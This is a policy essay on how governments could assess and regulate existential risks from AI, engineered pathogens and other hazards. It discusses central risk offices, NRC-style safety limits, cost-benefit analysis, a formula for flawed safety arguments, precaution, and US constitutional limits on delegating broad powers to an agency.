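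Requiring an annual catastrophe plan would fill part of the gap that Livermore describes, because an agency would have to write one even if it planned no rules. But Phillips-Robins himself reports that existing duties to hold planning meetings and submit agendas to OIRA have become "rote" and have little practical effect. The catastrophe plans could easily become rote too, with officials resubmitting last year's text, unless somebody senior read them and asked hard questions.

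### What happened to Circular A-4

The Biden administration revised the circular. In *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, Febrizio, Hay and Xie date the draft to April 2023 and the final version to November, and describe the changes as the first proposed since 2003. The draft would have given more weight to harm in the distant future and counted harm outside the United States more readily. Both changes matter for catastrophic risk, regardless of what the circular said about catastrophes.

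The new version of Circular A-4 lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded it and went back to the 2003 text (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Cordes, an economist who reviewed the draft for the government, thinks the 2003 text still gives useful guidance but could have been better. Under that text, an analysis should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately.

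OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains that historically independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, must now submit their draft rules to OIRA too. Depending on whether they cared about catastrophic risk, a president could use this wider White House power to press more agencies to act or to hold up their rules.

Individual agencies have also changed their methods. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other techniques. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's reason was that the dollar figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. The agency will still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent, and its duties under the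 Clean Air Act have not changed. But officials could make the same objection to any estimate of the benefits of preventing an engineered pandemic, for which the evidence is much weaker than for air pollution.

### Three lines of defence in Britain

Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, proposed changing how the British government handles extreme risks. He borrowed the three lines from finance and other industries, where the people who run a business manage its risks, a separate risk department checks their work, and auditors check both.

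In Ord's version, departments would be responsible for the risks. Eight new units inside them, each with two to six civil servants, would work on AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international cooperation. The biological unit, for instance, would belong to the health department and also work on biological weapons. Ord insists that the units be part of their departments, not extensions of the centre of government.

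A chief risk officer would head a central Office for Risk Management and report to both the head of the civil service and an oversight committee with an independent chair. Ord wants somebody senior who cares more about extreme risks than about promotion. The officer could assign a risk to a particular minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The office would check whether departments' plans were good enough, train officials, and assess both how likely each danger was and how vulnerable the country was to it.

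The auditor would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of the government and able to raise its own money. Its staff of 13 would include technical experts and former civil servants, who would make sure its recommendations were practical. The head of the institute would also chair the oversight committee. This would give the chief risk officer a powerful ally outside government, but also make the auditor partly responsible for the work it audits. If the officer followed the institute's advice and it turned out badly, the institute would have to criticise its own advice.

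Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, about half for the three lines and half for the first changes the officer wanted to make. He justifies the spending partly by a rough estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and partly by Britain's record. He quotes Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who point out that the last national risk register before Covid-19 expected an emerging infectious disease to cause up to 100 deaths. The influenza plan did not mention lockdowns. The national risk assessment did not include volcanic ash until 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was evidence of the danger from the 1700s. There was no established process for checking whether departments' plans were adequate.

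Britain has since adopted measures similar to parts of this scheme, though not necessarily because of Ord. A House of Lords committee recommended a government chief risk officer in December 2021. A year later, the government instead created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office to set guidance and encourage good practice, which is much weaker than assigning risks to ministers. In 2023 it also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which is far larger than the AI unit Ord imagined. The institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities but cannot stop companies from releasing them.

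The official inquiry into Covid-19 cast some doubt on leaving risks with departments. Britain had made its health department responsible for preparing for a pandemic, and the inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that a single department could not properly prepare for an emergency affecting the whole of society. It recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on such emergencies, and that the government create an independent statutory body to assess preparedness and advise on it. This body would resemble Ord's institute but have a firmer legal basis.

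### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The United States put central coordination into a statute, but Congress weakened the arrangement as the bill progressed. *Senate Report 117-254* describes the original plan for an interagency committee that would assess the risks and check whether the government could keep working through each of them. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2022) would have had a senior representative of the president and a FEMA official co-chair the committee. The final law has no such committee and leaves coordination to Homeland Security and FEMA.

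Supporters had hoped that an assessment would lead to better preparation. *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists' case for the bill, compared the $16 trillion that Covid-19 had cost the country with the $65 billion that the White House thought it would take to help prevent the next pandemic.

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. It was to include experts' estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, an analysis of the most worrying threats, a forecast for the next decade and recommendations for legislation. Homeland Security commissioned the research from RAND, whose newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the assessment at the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The assessment does not necessarily reflect the department's views.

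| Hazard | Worst effects | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises governments and economies, or leaves humans without power | Deeply uncertain, depends on human decisions | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | Global destruction, possibly extinction | An object about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Geological record and observations of space |
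| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths, possibly extinction | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Good for the near future, less certain for later decades |
| Severe pandemics | Mass illness and death, economic disruption | Human behaviour makes them more likely, while science may make them less severe | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
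| Supervolcanoes | Damaged ecosystems, followed by social instability and deaths | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weak on when, where and global effects |

RAND expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade and most of the other risks to rise, though it had little confidence about the size of any change for AI. Its summary gives no combined figure for the next 30 years, which was the first thing the law asked for. RAND explains in the assessment why it did not focus on probabilities.

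RAND's estimates also differ from Ord's. Ord gives warming of more than six degrees a chance of about 5 per cent, while RAND puts the chance of warming above four degrees at less than 1 per cent. The two figures may cover different periods, but an official deciding whether extreme climate change deserved its own unit could reach a different conclusion depending on which one they used.

RAND recommended more research and international cooperation, and plans for hazards where the evidence was good enough. Making plans depend on evidence is sensible for asteroids, but for AI and engineered pathogens it could mean waiting until something has gone wrong. RAND partly dealt with this by also recommending plans that allow for uncertainty nobody can resolve.

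Besides an assessment, the law requires Homeland Security to add an annex to each federal operational plan, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that power, transport and communications have failed, that state governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

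It is unclear whether the annexes exist or the exercise has taken place. The U.S. Code sets no date for the annexes, and the deadlines for the exercise and the later report depend on them. The department could therefore put off all three indefinitely without missing a deadline. The strategy would in any case deal with survivors' needs, not prevention. The law also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

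The ten-year gap between assessments is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but far too long for AI.

### What central direction can and cannot do

The main attraction of this approach is that it is cheap. Ord's whole scheme would cost about as much each year as the owners of two American reactors pay in regulatory fees. The comparison favors his scheme because his officials, unlike nuclear regulators, would not inspect anything, but a government could still fund it without a budget dispute. Experts would also stay in the departments that already employ them.

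Departments have useful powers that they may not be using. They can attach safety conditions to research grants, buy vaccines, improve monitoring and rewrite emergency plans. In 2014, the United States paused certain virus experiments by withholding federal money, without a new agency or statute. For natural hazards, where there is nobody to license, a determined central office could do most of a dedicated agency's work.

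Central direction could do much less about a private project. Suppose a privately funded virology laboratory wants to alter a virus in a way that no current rule covers, and a company wants to train a dangerous AI model. A chief risk officer could ask the health and business departments what they intended to do. If neither department had the legal power to demand a risk assessment or order a halt, they could only ask the laboratory and the company to cooperate. The officer could tell ministers about the gap in the law, and Livermore's working group could tell Congress, but the projects could go ahead in the meantime. Arvidsson's submission duty would still need a statute and somebody to enforce it.

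Central direction also depends heavily on the attention of whoever is in charge. OIRA works for the president, so it is poorly placed to object to a project the president wants. Private companies have had the same trouble with their risk officers. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer to another job in 2007, the year before it collapsed. Ord tries to guard against this with the independent chair and the outside institute, but a prime minister could still ignore both.

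The American experience suggests that speed and permanence are hard to combine. A president can start a review with one order and the next president can end it with another, as happened to the revised circular. A statute is harder to undo, but the one Congress passed in 2022 mostly requires documents. A legislature could do better by giving the central office a protected budget, fixed dates, and a right to a public answer from any department that rejected its advice. American financial regulators have a similar duty to explain themselves to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The office would then be much like a small dedicated agency, although it still could not issue licenses.

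## How would the agency decide which risks are acceptable?

An agency that licenses dangerous projects must refuse some of them, and rejected applicants will want to know why. No virology laboratory or AI developer can prove that its work carries no risk, so officials would need a way to decide how much risk to accept. They could set a numerical limit, weigh each project's risks against its benefits, or ask how far they can trust the applicant's safety argument. Some writers think officials should instead avoid the worst possible outcome. Regulators have used numerical limits and cost-benefit analysis for decades, but rarely for dangers to everyone alive.

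### The NRC's safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. For more than twenty years, regulators approved reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, describes how the agency's outside advisers pressed for a more exact standard. In 1976 they suggested that an accident as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once in a million years at any one reactor.

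Three Mile Island gave the idea more support, and in 1986 the NRC adopted two general goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of any individual. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. The commissioners then attached two numbers:

- For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents.
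- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Accidents kill roughly five in every 10,000 Americans each year, so the limit on sudden deaths works out at about five in ten million.

The NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Its staff gave up trying to define a large release in 1993, after finding that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the limits on individual risk. Specialists could not settle what counted as a large release from a reactor, so an agency for existential risk would probably struggle to define an AI catastrophe.

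### Why limits on individual risk fail for extinction

Suppose 2,000 people live within a mile of a reactor and each has a yearly risk of five in ten million. The reactor would then kill one of them about every thousand years. Now suppose a laboratory's experiment exposes everyone on Earth to the same yearly risk, because it might cause human extinction. Each person is no worse off than the reactor's neighbours, but the expected loss is

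8,000,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 4,000 deaths a year.

That figure leaves out everyone who might have been born later. A limit on individual risk works for reactors because only a limited number of people live near one.

In 1985 the NRC's advisers pointed out that the cancer limit did not really limit the risk to society, because it took no account of how many people were affected. Their trial proposal of 1980 had included separate limits on total deaths. It had also given extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If officials applied this by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The numbers in the final policy included neither feature.

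Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a guideline on total deaths. Since 2001 it has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly probability is above one in 5,000. Nobody designed this figure for extinction, but if the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about one in 800 billion a year, which is too low for any scientist to show that a new experiment met it.

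The aviation standard sounds almost as strict. It allows a failure that could destroy an aircraft about once in a billion flight hours. The world's airlines fly roughly 80 million hours a year, so a failure at that rate would destroy an aircraft about once every 12 years. If an AI system ran day and night with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction each hour, the yearly risk would be about one in 114,000, or 70,000 expected deaths. The standard is strict enough for aircraft because each one carries a few hundred people at most.

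The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that airlines have about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species. He does not specify what would correspond to a flight. If it were the launch of one AI model, the bound would allow up to 800 expected deaths per launch, and the total would depend on the number of launches.

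Limiting the risk of each project doesn't limit the total risk. If an agency licensed 1,000 projects, each with a yearly extinction risk of one in ten million, the combined risk would be about one in 10,000 a year, or 1 per cent a century. The agency would need to cap the total and divide it among hazards. The NRC's advisers supported a similar principle within a single plant, that no one safety issue should account for more than about a tenth of any limit. A body that oversees several hazards has an advantage over separate regulators, which could each regard their own share of the risk as negligible.

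### How the NRC uses its goals

Even for reactors, the NRC staff use the safety goals mainly to judge whether the rules are strict enough. The NRC presumes that a plant that follows the rules is safe enough, and does not decide individual licences by comparing a calculated risk with a safety goal. In 1990 the commissioners concluded that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its probability. An agency for existential risk would have the same difficulty measuring the probability of a terrorist attack with an engineered virus.

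An applicant whose licence depended on a risk estimate would also have good reason to keep recalculating it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, compared two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which have the same design and owner. The first calculations put the risk of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation it was only twice as high. The corrections may have been justified, but a regulator who had relied on the earlier figure would have been badly misled about one of the plants. Price recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA managers were aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

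A limit alone also gives an applicant no reason to improve once it has met the limit. Nuclear regulators have dealt with this by also requiring companies to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable." The NRC has proposed dropping that requirement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'*. The NRC's chairman says the change makes the rules clearer without reducing safety.

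### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Cost-benefit analysis accounts for the number of people at risk, which a limit on individual risk does not. American agencies start with what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

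Shulman and Thornley use this method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a risk of about 17 per cent a century. If that risk is constant, it is about 1.85 per cent a decade. Each American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

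They propose a set of measures, including vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, AI safety research, and steps to make nuclear war less likely. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The table compares their cautious assumptions with the ones they find more reasonable.

| | Cautious assumptions | More reasonable assumptions |
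|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk over ten years | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | About 180,000 | About 920,000 |
| Value of each life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Total benefit | $646 billion | About $8 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | About $1.60 | About $20 |

The cautious version assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Even then, about $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so people could support the spending without caring about foreigners or future generations.

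This is a strong argument for spending money, but a licensing agency would instead have to estimate what an applicant's project might cost the public. At $11.8 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.9 quadrillion, so a project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would have an expected cost of $3.9 billion. That cost would be $94 billion if the agency counted everyone in the world, or $600 million if it used Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the loss of humanity. A project that promised benefits of $10 billion would pass on Posner's figure and the American one, but fail on the global one. All three calculations also use the method beyond its intended scope, because what people say they would pay to avoid a small personal risk doesn't measure how much they value their country's survival.

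### Guesses and future people

The obvious objection to Shulman and Thornley is that nobody has measured these probabilities. They reply that the estimates need not be exact, since it is often enough to know that a risk is above some low level. That is true of the overall risk, which does not appear in the table. But the result depends heavily on how much the measures would reduce that risk. On the cautious assumptions, they break even if they cut it by about 0.06 percentage points, so a cut of 0.05 would not be enough.

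To support their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit what is known about ours. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. The thought experiment expresses their judgement clearly but provides no evidence for it.

They have better evidence for ordinary pandemics than for AI, which has no similar historical record. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, have struck about once a century. Reducing the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

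Some critics think that officials should not put numbers on such dangers. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King say that people can talk about catastrophic pandemics and nuclear annihilation "only in terms of stories". Phillips-Robins disagrees because officials have to make a decision, even if it is to do nothing. A person who takes the subway to work acts as though the chance of a terrorist attack there is negligible, even if she refuses to name a figure. This is a good reply to anyone who uses uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it shows only that a decision implies some range of probabilities. It gives an official no grounds for choosing a particular figure or defending it to an applicant.

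Extreme outcomes cause a further problem when analysts do not know how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. The economist Martin Weitzman used the example of climate change. Phillips-Robins reports a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the probabilities follow the usual bell curve, but the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 per cent if the curve has a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are much less rare. Weitzman showed that with a fat enough tail and some common economic assumptions, the expected loss becomes infinite and society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. An analyst can avoid this result by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap.

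Counting future people can have much the same effect. Suppose extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it would carry an expected loss of 100,000 lives, or $700 billion at $7 million per life, and hardly any research could justify that. But if the analyst discounts future lives at 7 per cent a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 of one saved today, and lives in the more distant future hardly count at all. The choice of discount rate could therefore determine the agency's decision before it examined the project.

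Shulman and Thornley leave most future people out of the calculation because voters would soon remove a government that gave those people full weight. Such a government might pay scientists to abandon any field with a tiny risk, build sealed colonies to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would be acceptable to voters and reduce existential risk by almost as much. Phillips-Robins wants officials to make their case in words as well as numbers, and adds that a claim to save ten lives deserves more trust than a claim to save billions. That is sensible advice for most agencies, but an agency for existential risk would routinely receive claims about billions of lives.

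### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

An official could also look at how an applicant arrived at its number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the problem that came up with the colliders, that an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

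P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. It is the only one of these quantities that appears in the applicant's report.

Suppose a laboratory claims a risk of one in a billion. An official thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The formula gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = about 0.000001,

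or one in a million, which is a thousand times the laboratory's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The laboratory could not fix this by claiming an even smaller number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one). With the same two guesses about flaws, that figure still gives an overall risk of one in a million. The laboratory would do better to have independent scientists check the argument, or to show that an error in it would be harmless.

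Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. One study estimated that if every medical journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying errors.

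"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because two pieces of software used different units. If an official is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure of the model and 99.9 per cent sure of the calculation, the chance of at least one error is about 1.2 per cent.

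The four headings of Arvidsson's reliability review would help an official estimate the chance of a flaw, but not so much the probability of catastrophe if there is a flaw. The overall result is very sensitive to both. The table shows how different guesses change a claimed risk of one in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
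|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | About 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 80,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million | About 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | About 16 |

Ord and colleagues concede that few people would claim to know how likely a disaster is if a safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculated how low that risk would have to be to meet a hypothetical limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without a good argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not settle whether the collider was safe.

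Extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate of 50 per cent, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The method doesn't permanently rule out every project, because a second argument that does not rely on the first one's assumptions can make up for a flaw in the first, as long as both don't fail for the same reason. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the official should believe the laboratory, the overall risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the laboratory's claim.

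The formula only corrects a probability, so an official who uses it still needs a limit or a cost-benefit test to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Precaution and the worst case

Under most versions of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a grave threat even if nobody knows how likely it is. Under maximin, a strict version, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive for new technologies.

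Phillips-Robins illustrates a problem with maximin using a hypothetical heart drug that would almost certainly save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a long-term danger that could harm millions. Under maximin the regulator must reject the drug, however small that chance is. He also follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in arguing that precaution often gives no answer, because both acting and not acting can be dangerous. For example, research on a virus might cause a pandemic or help to stop one. Maximin also cannot rank options that all leave some possibility of disaster, as most pandemic policies do.

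Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, thinks maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) is generally a bad rule for regulators. But in a 2020 article he described four conditions under which it can make sense. In the first two, the worst case is either terrible and fairly likely, or very unlikely but so terrible that preventing it is still worth the cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could lead to the same decision in both. Maximin adds more in the other two, when the probabilities have a fat tail or when officials cannot assign any probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein is wary of using it if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large benefits.

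Those conditions could help an agency with some applications. If a virology laboratory could learn nearly as much from a harmless relative of the virus, officials would lose little by refusing permission for the dangerous version and would not need to know its exact risk. An AI developer's application would be much harder to decide. The developer could claim that its model might cure diseases or protect against other countries' models, and officials would have to judge how large those benefits were, which would again require estimating probabilities.

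### Can one standard cover several hazards?

The NRC has had trouble applying a single measure of risk even to reactors. For decades it has used a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 years as a benchmark, but a melted core means little for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. The NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors let developers use measures of risk tailored to their own designs, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*. The rules rely on probabilistic risk assessments, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises developers to start work on these early. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed its proposal on health objectives before finishing the rules.

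Viruses and AI models differ from each other far more than two kinds of reactor do. The flawed-argument formula greatly changes the risk estimate for a collider or virus experiment whose sponsors claim a minute risk. When the claimed risk is already high, a small chance of error barely changes it, perhaps from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. If officials believed anything like that figure, the most dangerous AI projects would exceed every numerical limit discussed here, and arguments about hidden flaws would hardly matter. A cost-benefit analyst might still approve some of them if the promised benefits were large enough.

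A common limit in expected deaths would at least treat the hazards alike, but it would be hard to choose. A limit of 4,000 expected deaths a year would allow far more harm than the public usually tolerates from one project. A limit of one expected death a year would require the yearly risk of extinction to be below one in 8 billion. An applicant whose safety argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed would then have to show that the risk was below one in 8 million even if the argument was flawed. Hardly any applicant could show that for a new technology, so the strict limit would amount to a ban.

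Refused applicants would also go to court, where American judges have tended to consider the risk to each person separately. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the government had not shown that the existing risk was significant. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might be. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction falls between those examples, and an agency could reasonably fear that a judge would ignore the 8,000 deaths expected from a risk of that size. Phillips-Robins adds that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. An agency might therefore find it easier to defend granting a licence than refusing one.

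A legislature could reduce this imbalance by making the applicant prove its case. Price supports this burden of proof for existential risks, because wrongly dismissing a danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. The agency could then refuse a virology laboratory's application because nobody outside the laboratory had checked its calculations, or because two of its safety arguments depended on the same untested assumption. A judge can examine these reasons much more easily than a claim that the risk is one in a million rather than one in a billion.

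The most workable arrangement would probably use different standards for different decisions. Officials would rely on an applicant's risk estimate only after independent scientists had tested the argument behind it. They would write rules for each hazard using a limit on total expected deaths, much as the NRC uses its safety goals. They would then use cost-benefit analysis to decide which further precautions were worthwhile, and apply maximin only where refusing a project meant giving up little. The legislature would have to set the limit on expected deaths, because science cannot establish how many are acceptable.

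## Could the agency obtain broad powers and keep them?

A dedicated agency would need power over projects that nobody has thought of yet. The simplest statute would require it to "prevent existential risk from any technology" and leave the rest to its officials. American judges have made such broad wording much less useful in recent years, and they now let the president dismiss the heads of most regulators. Britain's Parliament has more freedom than Congress to confer such powers, and the European Union has less. An agency that obtained the powers might not keep them, since several bodies that governments set up to look after the future lost theirs within a decade.

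### How much can Congress hand over?

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under this test, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) restated in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

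The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay for it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. An advocacy group objected that the law set no ceiling. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* reports that Justice Elena Kagan rejected the idea that Congress must always set a numerical limit on such programmes. The Court has not struck down an act of Congress for delegating too much power since 1935.

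The one-sentence mandate has a general policy, to prevent human extinction, but its boundaries are harder to find. "Any technology" excludes almost nothing, and "prevent" doesn't specify how much risk officials may accept or what cost they may impose. Courts have accepted equally vague wording, such as the FCC's duty to license broadcasters in the public interest, but that wording gives the FCC power only over broadcasters. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed in the 2025 case that how much discretion is acceptable depends on the scope of the power. In 1935 the Court struck down a law that let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any trade. An agency for all technology would be closer to that scheme than to the telephone fund.

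Judges would probably narrow the statute rather than strike it down. In the 1980 benzene case, the leading opinion read a requirement of "significant" risk into the workplace safety law, partly because the law might have been unconstitutional without it. Kagan also read the FCC's powers narrowly before upholding them, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out. The agency could therefore win in court and still have a smaller mandate than Congress intended.

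The 2025 ruling also matters to an agency that relies on applicants' staff, as the FAA relies on Boeing's. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* explains that the FCC made all the decisions itself and took only non-binding advice from the private company that helps run the fund. If an AI developer's employees approved models on the agency's behalf, the agency would need the final say.

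### Extraordinary powers need clear words

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims extraordinary power must point to clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a climate rule that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal.

A 2021 ruling is closer to existential risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions under a 1944 law that lets it make the rules it judges necessary to prevent diseases from spreading between states. The Court ended the ban, holding that the law was too thin a basis for such a sweeping measure. The law lists examples such as fumigation and pest control, which the Court took as a sign of what Congress had in mind. If an agency stopped every large AI training run in the country under a duty to "prevent existential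 risk", it would be relying on similar wording without an ongoing pandemic to support its case.

The doctrine has since become less settled. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six justices held in February 2026 that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". That would not help the agency much, because the Court struck down the tariffs anyway. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected an argument that an agency for existential risk would be tempted to make, that emergency powers are exempt from the doctrine.

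### Who interprets the statute, and who imposes the fines?

Until 2024, a rule known as Chevron deference, after a 1984 case, required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under that rule, the agency could have hoped to settle unclear words itself. *The Administrative State* (2025), a paper by the law firm Stevens & Lee, describes how the Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright*. A judge would now decide whether "existential risk" includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, or whether a natural virus in a laboratory freezer counts as a "technology".

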